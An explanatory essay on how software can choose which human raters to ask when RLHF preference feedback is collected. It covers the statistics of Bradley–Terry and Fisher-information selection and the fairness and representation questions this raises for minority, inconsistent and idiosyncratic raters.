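# Who gets asked when human feedback is collected for maximum information

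## How human feedback is collected and how software chooses whom to ask

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Chatbot developers use it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. A person who gives these judgments is called a rater, or in some papers an annotator, labeler or teacher. Raters cost money, so some researchers let software pick the questions whose answers should teach the model most. A few let the software pick the rater too, so a rule meant to save money also determines whose preferences the model learns.

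### One comparison, from the screen to the model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the process into three stages. First, the developer trains a language model on example answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

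The survey follows one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. The chatbots were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

Rating screens vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early one from the AI company Anthropic, where the rater chats with the model and marks a preference between two candidate replies at the bottom. Raters used an eight-point scale, but before training the developers kept only which reply was preferred and discarded how strong the preference was. Training usually ignores the rater's identity too, because the standard reward model treats every answer as if it came from the same source.

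The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training on the PRISM comparison raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would fit the choices equally well. Later, the language model being trained answers thousands of other prompts, and training reinforces the answers that score high. A rater who liked a careful answer about South Africa therefore slightly shifts the final system toward careful answers to questions that rater never saw.

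### The rule that links scores to choices

People misclick, tire and change their minds, so the reward model needs a choice rule that leaves room for error. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. With a term for the rater's reliability, it reads:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the reward gap, the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The consistency parameter β, which most papers call rationality, measures how reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. If the gap is 2 and β = 1, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the rater picks A with probability 1/1.135, or 88 percent. With the same gap, a rater with β = 0.25 picks A 62 percent of the time. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, however large the gap.

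Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, observe that almost all deployed systems treat feedback as coming from one teacher with a fixed error rate. They cite three well-known projects that did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time. Researchers who drop this assumption usually give each rater a separate β. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a separate β for each topic, because someone can judge legal answers well but answers about jazz poorly.

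All these versions use a single Δ for all raters. Raters may differ in how reliably they follow the common scores, but the formula cannot represent a rater with different preferences.

### Choosing the next question

In active learning, the software uses what the model has learned so far to decide which data people should label next. RLHF mostly doesn't use active learning. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes random pairs combined with Bradley–Terry scoring as the de facto standard.

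Asking raters to compare random pairs of answers wastes effort, because some pairs barely differ. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." teaches the model almost nothing, whereas a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which label the rater prefers. Their team at Google DeepMind generated sixteen answers to each prompt, scored them with 100 slightly different versions of the reward model's scoring layer, and asked about the pair on which those versions disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched conventional training on 200,000, although part of the gain came from updating the models continuously as choices arrived. Another reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the choices in place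 of human raters, so there was only one set of preferences to learn and no decision about whom to ask.

Many of these methods try to maximize information gain, the expected reduction in the model's uncertainty from one more answer. For each candidate question, the software calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then asks the question with the largest expected reduction. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this criterion for a robot that learns how one person wants it to carry a knife or a coffee cup around a kitchen.

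Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a reward gap of +2 and a reward gap of −2 between two answers, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. Asking a rater with β = 1 to compare the answers removes 0.47 bits on average, asking a rater with β = 0.25 removes 0.04, and asking a rater with β = 0 removes none. The first rater's response is more than ten times as informative as the second's, so choosing whom to ask, as well as what to ask, can increase the information gained.

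Shortcuts that work well for choosing questions can fail for choosing raters. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos approximate information gain by how close a comparison is to fifty-fifty. In their simulations with 100 items, the method needed on average fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. But a rater who answers at random makes every comparison fifty-fifty, so the same shortcut would favor that rater. A rule for choosing people has to separate the model's uncertainty, which an answer can reduce, from the rater's noise, and that requires an estimate of each rater's β.

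### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Fisher information measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from a rater's answer. An answer is informative when a small change in that quantity would noticeably shift the odds of the rater choosing A, so software learns little by asking a rater who would choose A almost regardless. The calculation needs only the current best estimate of the quantity, so it takes less computation than tracking the full range of possible values.

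Reward models have many unknown parameters (3,072 in one experiment by Liu and colleagues), so Fisher information becomes a matrix that describes how precisely the data determine every combination of parameters. To compare two possible questions, the software has to reduce each matrix to one number. D-optimal design uses the determinant. The parameter values that still fit the data form an egg-shaped region around the best estimate, and a larger determinant means a smaller region.

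The determinant is the product of the precisions along the axes of the confidence ellipsoid, so for a given total it is larger when the precisions are more even. Precisions of 5 and 5 multiply to 25, while 9 and 1 multiply to only 9. A D-optimal rule therefore moves on to the directions where the model's estimates are least precise. These directions are features of answers, such as length or caution. The determinant doesn't measure how many people are asked, so a design can cover every feature evenly while putting all its questions to a handful of raters.

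### Choosing the next rater

Liu and colleagues apply the rule to questions and raters together. At each step, their software computes, for every available pairing of a comparison with a rater, what the determinant would become if that rater answered. It then asks the rater in the best pairing to judge that comparison, refits the reward model and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues also prove that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative.

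They first tested the method in a simulation with 20 raters and a limit of 1,000 answers to questions chosen from 10,000 candidate comparisons. Most of the improvement came from choosing the questions. The average error in the estimated reward parameters was 3.30 with random selection, 2.16 when the software chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the questions, and 1.25 when it chose both.

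The test on human data used PRISM, with its raters sorted into 14 clusters. Reward models trained on up to 5,000 selected comparisons each picked the best of two to four answers, and the test looked up the scores people had given the chosen answers. Those scores averaged 69.7 with joint selection and 68.7 with random selection when the software chose in batches of 50, and 69.8 and 69.3 in batches of 100. These gains are small, and the feedback had already been collected, so choosing a rater meant choosing which cluster's existing feedback to use.

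Freedman and colleagues add price and timing to the choice of rater. At each step, their software decides whether to ask anyone, and weighs an accurate, expensive rater against a cheap, erratic one. They demonstrate it on recommending academic conferences and on evaluating COVID-19 vaccines with unreliable tests, and call these applications a proof of concept. They state that their raters all share the same underlying preferences.

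Such a rule can also serve goals other than gaining information. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) selects annotators to capture diverse judgments on matters such as hate speech, on the grounds that treating all disagreement as noise can exclude minority voices.

### How common the practice is

On the public evidence, choosing raters by information gain is still a research proposal. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026), a paper on whose preferences to collect, cites as related research one 2026 study, by Ding and colleagues, that selects respondents and questions jointly by information gain. The paper does not describe this as an industry practice.

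Even choosing questions this way is far from routine. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 120 who had used a computational method to cope with a shortage of labeled data, 63, or just over half, had tried active learning, compared with 20 percent in a similar survey in 2009. The newer figure is probably too high, because the organizers wrote personally to about 600 people who had published on active learning. Respondents described 33 actual projects with human annotators since 2020, and only two of these used a model with a billion parameters or more, which is small by the standards of current chatbots. The survey dealt with choosing which texts to label, and respondents named the involvement of several annotators as one of the main obstacles.

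Commercial collection looks different from the algorithms above. Lambert describes developers who contract with data vendors, agree on detailed instructions and receive comparisons in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of roughly $500,000. The vendor organizes the workforce, and Lambert mentions no step where software picks a rater for each question. A system that assumes a single canonical teacher would have no use for such a step. However, a company could be selecting raters by information gain without publishing that it does. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open preference data and the methods behind it.

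### Three points at which a voice can be lost

Selection by information gain can only choose among people already in the rater pool. Recruitment happens earlier and shapes every project, whether or not it uses active learning. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the raters behind an influential 2022 Anthropic dataset all lived in the United States, that 68 percent were White, and that more than 70 percent had a university degree. Anthropic favored the most prolific workers on a crowdwork platform but did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI did use agreement with its own researchers as one of its four criteria for selecting labelers, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). People who fail such a test never see a comparison, whatever selection rule is used later.

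Developers can recruit raters more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were instructed to follow their own preferences and values.

The methods above apply when software selects raters from the pool. A rater can pass every recruitment test and still receive few or no questions because the software predicts that their answers would add little information.

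An answer can also lose influence after the rater has given it, through its weight in training. Unequal weights can arise unintentionally, as in the five-country dataset, where the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If every comparison counts the same, the busiest rater has several times the influence of a typical one. Developers also discard batches that they judge to be of poor quality. Where a reward model includes β, each answer's effect on the scores is proportional to β, so answers from a rater with an estimated β near zero hardly change the model. A low estimate can therefore make a person both less likely to be asked and less influential when they answer.

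### Three raters

Whether any of this is a loss worth worrying about depends on who drops out. Three invented people stand for the cases that matter.

Noor is a minority rater, meaning she has stable preferences that few people share. On questions about serious medical decisions, she prefers answers that include the patient's family in the decision. About one person in ten agrees with her, and she chooses the same way each time she sees the question.

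Tom is an inconsistent rater. When he compares the same two medical answers on Monday and again on Thursday, he picks a different one each time, and swapping their order on the screen often changes his choice.

Ilse is an idiosyncratic rater, whose preferences are as stable and predictable as Noor's but match no sizeable group. She dislikes getting advice from a machine on any subject and always picks the answer that recommends least, even when it is less complete.

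All three raters compare the same two answers. Answer A firmly advises the patient to decide alone, while answer B mentions that some families decide together. Most raters prefer A. Noor picks B because it includes the family, Ilse picks B because it gives less advice, and Tom picks B today but might pick A another day. The dataset records all three choices as identical preferences for B.

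## Deciding what raters' answers are for and who has a claim to be asked

A developer can't tell whether losing Noor, Tom or Ilse matters until it decides what it wants their answers for. It might want raters to apply the company's own policy on medical advice, or it might want to find out which advice is sound or which advice patients would like. It might also want the public to settle how a chatbot should talk about families. These purposes call for different people, so the developer has to choose one before choosing a selection rule.

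In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence about facts or the community's preferences, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Coyne's advice differs between the two kinds of evidence.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | Majority answer |
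| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree | Majority answer, usually |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of these checks | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these checks | A rule that is fair to those who lose |

### The roles in published projects

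In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. If a rater disagrees with the designers, the rater is wrong, and the designers can overrule the answer without hesitation.

Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with the researchers, both on flagging sensitive text and on comparing outputs. They acknowledged that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors', and said they did not claim either group was the right source. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, but most comparisons went to a single contractor, so most of this disagreement was not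 recorded.

Whether a cutoff like this excludes Noor depends on how many of the test questions are about family decisions. Suppose she agrees with the researchers on 80 percent of ordinary comparisons and on none about family decisions. She scores 76 percent and passes if family decisions make up one test question in twenty, but scores 64 percent and fails if they make up one in five.

When a rater's answer is used as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds. On questions of fact, several raters can be more accurate than one. If three people each judge correctly 70 percent of the time, independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. On questions of preference, there is no correct answer for raters to converge on, so the result to report is the split itself, such as 90–10.

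Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project here. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They spot-checked raters' writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. They did not filter raters by agreement with Anthropic's researchers, which was poor, at about 63 percent. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve them as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But when they chose which raters to keep working with, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. Tom could pass a writing check because it does not show whether he repeats his choices, but Ilse might fail it because she has little to say to a machine.

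In the authority role, an answer counts because of who gave it. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have that authority, but thinks a group could if it were a random or representative sample of the general population and the developer agreed to be bound by its answers, at least to some degree. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

Coyne's example is jury learning, a method for deciding whose labels a classifier should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's decision. Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times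 as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's implicit juries. These juries changed 14 percent of the classifications.

The choice of people clearly affects the result, but jury learning is an awkward model of authority. The moderator sets each group's share of the jury, whereas Coyne's condition requires a random or representative group, and the jurors never see the comment they supposedly judge.

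These projects all date from 2022, so they are not a reliable guide to current practice. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after that year. The five-country dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, whose raters answered for themselves, is one sign of a move away from extension.

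### One project, several roles

Some roles contradict each other. A developer can't treat raters as independent representatives and also remove those who disagree with its staff. Coyne calls such a conflict self-defeat. The roles of evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people accept a trial jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the court chose the jurors at random.

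Developers may mix roles out of habit. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a study of data annotation, describes crowdsourcing projects that choose annotators by past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others, whatever the task. Choosing for low disagreement is reasonable when raters are judging whether a dose is correct, but on a question about family involvement it favors people who hold the majority view.

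Vague instructions are also a problem. OpenAI's contractors had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that raters then have to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's standards. Coyne suspects that this confusion explains some of the low agreement among raters in published projects. It might also explain some of Tom's inconsistency, if he applies what he thinks is company policy on Monday and his own opinion on Thursday.

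Coyne proposes splitting the work and matching each part to a role. Judging factual accuracy requires evidence from people who know the subject. Offensiveness depends on what a community thinks, so judging it requires evidence about preferences. Tone can be left to the company, which has its own reputation at stake. For political controversies, Coyne recommends authority. A developer working on medical answers could therefore send dosage questions to pharmacists and settle the chatbot's tone in-house.

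Noor and the majority disagree on the harder question of how far families should take part in medical decisions. Reasonable people keep disagreeing about this, and no independent standard settles it. In such cases Coyne rules out the evidence role and allows either extension or authority. Extension plainly leaves the developer responsible for the result, but it also means a few designers decide for everyone.

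### What each role owes someone the software rarely asks

Suppose the software rarely asks Noor because it predicts that her answers would add little information. If the developer wants raters only to extend its own judgment, she has no complaint about being unrepresented, and Coyne calls worries about representation "simply misplaced" in that case. Noor could still object to advertising that presents the result as the public's values. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it makes responsibility appear to pass from the developer to the raters.

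When raters supply evidence about facts, her complaint depends on whether the prediction is right. If she would only repeat what others have already said, asking her wastes money. But if she has cared for a dying parent, she may foresee harms that other raters miss. Software that estimates information gain measures only how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the quantities already in its model. If the model has no quantity for the harm she has in mind, the software will score her answer as worthless, even if a person could learn a lot from it.

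When raters' answers are used as evidence of what people prefer, collecting them is like running an opinion poll. A random poll doesn't wrong the people it misses, because others with the same views can answer instead. But the results will be skewed if the software asks people like Noor too seldom. If they make up a tenth of the population and prefer B, while everyone else prefers A, then support for B is 10 percent. If they supply only a twentieth of the answers, the developer will estimate it at 5 percent. Noor's complaint is then that the estimate is wrong, and reweighting the answers could correct it.

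Her complaint is strongest under the authority role. Predictable answers are no reason to skip a representative, just as election officials do not turn away a voter whose choice everyone can guess.

Selecting raters by informativeness also undermines the authority of those who are asked. This is an inference from Coyne's account, which does not discuss this kind of selection. Nobody elected the raters, and the public never consented to them. Coyne argues that their only claim to authority is that they are a random and representative group. Software that maximizes information gain instead selects people it rates as consistent, whose answers bear on questions where the reward model's predictions are still uncertain. Those people are no longer a random draw, and nothing in the calculation keeps them representative. Their informativeness may give the developer a reason to believe them, but it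 gives the rest of the public no reason to accept their answers as a decision.

The developer can avoid this problem by drawing raters by lot and letting the software choose only the questions. Raters then keep their claim to be asked. They may also keep it if the software chooses people within quotas that preserve a representative mix. Reweighting the answers afterward can correct an estimate of public opinion, but it can't give a fair chance of taking part to people who never had one.

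### An equal chance of being asked

Noor, Tom and Ilse could each object to the selection rule itself, regardless of its results. If authority comes from random selection, every member of the public has a claim to an equal chance of being drawn. Most people never answer a question under a lottery, but that doesn't wrong them.

In survey research, a person's inclusion probability is the chance that they will be asked. Under Liu and colleagues' joint selection method, one rater at each step has an inclusion probability of one and everyone else has zero, unless there is a tie. A person could therefore have a probability of zero at every step of the project and never be asked.

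All three have this complaint equally, because it has nothing to do with the content or quality of their answers. That is hard to accept in Tom's case, since his answers distort the results somewhat. Imagine 100 raters, of whom 20 choose at random, while the other 80 split 72 to 8 in favor of A. The expected count is 82 to 18, which makes a view held by one in ten of the consistent raters look almost twice as common. A developer that wants evidence about preferences has good reason to correct for this distortion, but one that wants authority may have to accept it, just as careless voters' ballots still count in elections.

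Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, concludes that replacing elected national assemblies with random samples of citizens would lose too much talent and skill to be worthwhile. Comparing two chatbot answers usually takes far less skill than making laws, so choosing raters by lottery should lose less.

### Having someone like you among the raters

A random draw can still include nobody from a small group. Political theorists call it descriptive representation when representatives resemble the people they represent, in visible characteristics or shared experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* traces much of the debate to Hanna Pitkin, who argued in 1967 that constituents should choose representatives for what they do rather than how they look.

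Mansbridge defends descriptive representation in some circumstances, and her reasons depend on whether the assembly is deliberating or voting. Deliberation requires members who can supply the relevant facts and perspectives. One person per perspective is enough in theory, but she thinks disadvantaged groups often need more in practice, because members of a group differ among themselves and may not voice an unpopular view alone. When members vote on conflicting interests, each interest should carry weight in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

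Raters who compare answers on their own screens never deliberate, so they are closer to voters, and Noor's natural claim is to a tenth of the weight. Neither she nor anyone else in her group needs to supply the ratings, because for pure vote-counting Mansbridge accepts any mechanism that gives interests their proportional weight.

Ilse needs diversity, which is a different aim from proportional presence. Suppose one person in a thousand shares her preferences and the pool has 20 places. Proportional presence gives Noor's group two places and Ilse's none. A pool designed to cover as many outlooks as possible might include Ilse, but if every answer then counts equally, she has fifty times her proportional weight. That makes sense when the developer is looking for problems nobody has thought of, but much less sense when the developer is counting preferences.

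Critics often ask where such claims would stop, and whether left-handers should have representatives too. Mansbridge answers that they should when their perspective bears on the decision, as it does in the design of surgical instruments. By that test, Ilse has a good claim to be asked how readily a chatbot should give advice, but little claim to be asked which of two summaries reads better.

Tom's inconsistency doesn't give him a view in common with other raters that anyone could represent. Mansbridge suggests asking whether a group is scarce for reasons related to its ability to do the job. When a developer is measuring preferences, giving the same answer twice is part of the job. But if raters like Tom are inconsistent because they are reading in a second language, they may have needs in common, and the developer would want to know how well its chatbot serves them.

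Mansbridge also holds that special measures for a group make sense only when some process has pushed its numbers below what chance would produce. A selection rule could be such a process, so a designer should compare each group's share of the pool with its share of the questions the software asks. Choosing the groups is also a problem, because demographic categories are crude stand-ins for opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Iris Marion Young's example of a Latino representative who may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Ouyang and colleagues reported that for legal reasons they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, and instead asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize.

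### Having your word discounted

With a low consistency score, Noor would be asked fewer questions and have less influence. This resembles what the philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice unfairly lowers a speaker's credibility. In the central cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity.

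If software gives a consistent person like Noor a low score (a later section explains how this can happen), she gets less credibility than she deserves, but the prejudice is harder to find. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, notes that for Fricker the hearer is at fault both ethically and as a judge of evidence. A team that honestly chose a formula with no room for different preferences has so far only made a mistake. The charge of testimonial injustice becomes more plausible if Noor's view comes from her religion or culture, and the team learns that its formula marks such people as unreliable but keeps using it.

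*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) uses a looser standard. It treats shortfalls in credibility as something to measure, and counts them as injustice when they are systematic and structured by identity-based prejudice. It adds that when attention is scarce, undeserved credibility for one group can directly reduce another's. A feedback budget is scarce in the same way, since every question the software sends to an overrated rater is one it can't send to Noor.

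If Tom's low score is accurate, he has no complaint on this ground, because he gets the credibility his answers earn, at least on medical questions. He would have a complaint if the software applied that score to a subject on which he is steady. If the software gives Ilse a low score, that score is as inaccurate as Noor's, but no one has discounted her for belonging to a group. Her low score would be an error, but not a central case of testimonial injustice.

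The charge against giving some raters' answers less weight also depends on the raters' role. Raters who supply evidence are giving something like testimony, so the argument should be about their credibility. But discounting the answers of raters who hold authority is more like miscounting ballots, because their role is closer to that of voters.

### Knowing the rule and being able to contest it

People can't press any of these complaints effectively unless they can find out how the developer chose its raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two meanings of accountability that Mansbridge distinguishes in later work. Under one, constituents can punish a representative, typically at the next election. Under the other, the representative has to explain what they did and why. Raters can't vote a developer out, so they have to rely mostly on the developer explaining its decisions.

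A useful explanation of a feedback project would state which role the raters had, who was eligible, how the developer scored reliability and how often the software asked each group. Raters would also need somewhere to send objections. Outsiders can check these statements only if the data show which rater gave each answer. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) found in *From Efficiency to Equity* that several prominent preference datasets, including Anthropic's from 2022, do not identify individual raters. They recommend publishing anonymized identifiers. That carries some risk. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) warns that demographic data on raters raise concerns about privacy and misuse.

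All three raters have the same claim to an explanation, but they would use it differently. Noor could point to repeated comparisons on which she always chose the same way, and others who share her view could support her. Ilse could offer the same evidence but has no group to support her, so she depends more on a procedure open to individuals. An appeal might confirm Tom's score, or it might show that he tends to pick whichever answer appears first, which the developer can correct for by varying the order.

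Publishing every detail could lead some raters to memorize their choices, because they would know that repeating an earlier choice earns them more work. A developer can avoid this by disclosing that it tests for consistency, but not which questions are the tests.

### Getting worse answers

The complaints so far have concerned how developers treat raters, but most of the people a chatbot serves never rate anything. They care whether it works well for them. If training on majority preferences produces a chatbot that always tells patients to decide alone, people who share Noor's view get worse advice, whether or not they were in the rater pool.

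Gowaikar and colleagues calculate how often a model mispredicts each person's preferences, then compare the average error rate with the highest rate for any one person. Suppose the model is wrong 10 percent of the time for nine people and 60 percent for a tenth person. The average rate is 15 percent, but the highest is 60 percent. The researchers connect the highest rate to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. In one of their tests, 22 people chosen for their diversity made 19,990 comparisons of public spaces in Montreal. Across their tests, they found that models predicted some people's preferences better than others'.

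The measure suits Ilse because it counts her without requiring her to belong to a group. It handles Tom badly. If he really does choose at random, every model will mispredict half of his choices. The largest error then can't fall below 50 percent, and it would not change if Noor's error fell from 45 percent to 20. A designer who uses the measure should first estimate how predictable each person is, and judge the model against that.

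More questions may not solve the problem for Noor. If every user gets the same scores and most people prefer A, the chatbot will learn to produce A even when her group supplies its full tenth of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues recognized this and suggested giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text affects that group disproportionately. They also raised the possibility of models that different groups could adapt. Both remedies would still need data from people like Noor.

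### Do raters have any claim at all?

One objection is that raters are paid workers, not voters, so an employer can decide who does which task and nobody has a right to be offered a particular comparison. This seems right for the extension role. Raters in that role, Tom included, have the claims of workers, which include fair pay and some warning before the software stops sending them tasks.

The objection doesn't apply in the authority role, where the claim to an equal chance belongs to the members of the public from whom the developer draws its raters, and exists before anyone signs a contract. Payment doesn't cancel that claim, since courts pay jurors and some legislatures pay their members. A developer also can't consistently tell customers that the public shaped its chatbot and tell raters that they were only hired help.

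The best argument for selecting by informativeness is that accurate estimation serves minorities too. Each wasted question the software avoids leaves money for another. Noor might gain more from a model that describes her preferences precisely than from a few more questions, and Mansbridge's view that any mechanism will do for vote-counting supports this. But when a model has only one set of preferences for everybody, greater precision improves the estimate of those shared preferences without revealing Noor's. The argument works when the model can represent different groups' preferences. Even then, it addresses only complaints about poor service and wrong estimates, not those of someone who wanted a fair chance to take part or an explanation of the rule.

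A private company might reply that it needs no mandate from anyone. Coyne takes this seriously, because a developer has a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. Those interests give it a strong claim to decide its chatbot's style, but they count for less as the stakes rise and as people lose the ability to go elsewhere. A patient who dislikes a chatbot's manner can stop using it, but may have no choice if their hospital relies on the same system. A company that says it needs no mandate also should not claim one in its publicity.

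No pool of raters is fully representative. Ouyang and colleagues accept that nobody can align a system with everyone's preferences at once. Even *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, which proposes choosing or weighting raters by a lottery with quotas, concedes that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Mansbridge calls such democratic ideals regulative, meaning that people should aim at them without expecting to reach them fully.

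The size of a project's shortfall still matters, and so does the cause. Suppose people who share Noor's view are 10 percent of the public and 6 percent of the pool, but receive 2 percent of the questions. The drop from 10 to 6 percent may reflect who signs up for this kind of work, and closing that gap could be slow and expensive. The drop from 6 to 2 percent comes from the developer's selection rule. The developer can measure this drop from its logs and change the rule.

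## Who is chosen when all raters are assumed to want the same thing

It is easiest to see which raters a selection rule chooses if we assume, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that all raters have the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they follow them. Suppose Tom, who changes his mind between Monday and Thursday, has a consistency parameter β of 0.5, and the steadiest rater in the pool has a β of 4. A rule that maximizes information sends some comparisons to the steadiest rater, but for others Tom's answer carries hundreds of times more information.

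### How much one answer reveals about the gap

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a rater picks answer A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). To find the Fisher information in one answer, take the logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice and see how steeply it changes as Δ changes. If the rater picks A, the slope is β(1 − p). If the rater picks B, it is −βp. A steep slope means that the answer fits some values of Δ much better than others. Squaring the two slopes and weighting each by how often that answer occurs gives:

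I = p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

Greater consistency raises β² in this product, but it also pushes p toward 0 or 1, which shrinks p(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero shows that, for a given gap, information peaks where β|Δ| is about 2.4 and p is 0.92. The most informative rater for a comparison therefore gets it wrong about one time in twelve.

| Consistency β | Gap of 0.2 (close call) | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 (lopsided) |
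|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| 2.4 | 1.36 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |

After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI). At a gap of 1, reducing the standard error to 0.25 therefore takes about 36 answers from a rater with β = 2.4, 57 from the rater with β = 4, and 272 from Tom.

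The same formula is standard in the theory of exams, where β is a question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) notes the same trade-off, in which a more discriminating question gives more information about candidates near its level of difficulty, but the information falls off faster as candidates get further from that level.

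### Close calls and lopsided comparisons

When the gap is 0.2, every rater in the table is fairly close to equally likely to choose either option, and the information from an answer is close to β²/4. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this is the most any single answer can provide. On this comparison the steadiest rater gives 55 times as much information as Tom, so software that maximizes information won't ask Tom while someone steadier is available.

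At a gap of 3, the steadiest rater picks the worse answer only about six times in a million, so the software can already predict the choice. Tom picks the better one 82 percent of the time, and his answer carries nearly 380 times as much information. His answers become more informative than the steadiest rater's once the gap exceeds about 1.4. At a gap of 3, the rater with β = 1 is still slightly more informative than Tom, who becomes the most informative of the five only beyond a gap of about 3.3.

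Each column of the table shows whom the software would ask about one comparison. It does not show which comparison the software would choose. That choice also depends on how much the two answers differ in the features the model is learning about, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey.

All of this applies to estimating the size of the gap. If the software only has to determine which answer is better, consistency always helps. Xing derives the minimum number of rater answers this takes. To tell a gap of +0.2 from a gap of −0.2 with at most a 5 percent chance of error, the software needs at least 6 answers from the steadiest rater and at least 325 from Tom. For gaps of +3 and −3, the minimum is one answer from the steadiest rater and two from Tom. When the gap is large, very few answers from any rater are enough to establish its direction, and further answers only help estimate its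 size.

Published agreement rates give a rough idea of which situation is more common. Two equally consistent raters at the peak of the curve would agree with each other 85 percent of the time. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT agreed about 73 percent of the time. If all their comparisons had been alike, β|Δ| would be about 1.7, which is below the peak, where a steadier rater is more informative. The average surely covers a mix of easy and hard comparisons, and some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in preference. Still, the agreement rate suggests that raters like Tom would lose more questions than they gained.

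### Why a rater who gets only easy questions has less influence

Suppose the software sends every rater twenty questions, but all of Tom's are lopsided. Anyone who counted questions per rater would conclude that the project treated him equally. His answers might show that a careful medical answer beats a rude and mistaken one by 3 points instead of 2.5, but the chatbot would give the careful answer in either case.

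When two good answers are nearly tied, a few ratings can reverse their order, and that order determines what the chatbot tells people. Training pushes the chatbot toward the highest-scoring answers, so it ends up choosing among good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that errors in the reward model's scores for the best answers do far more damage to the trained model than errors for the worst ones. A rater who never compares two good answers therefore has no influence on the comparisons that most affect the chatbot.

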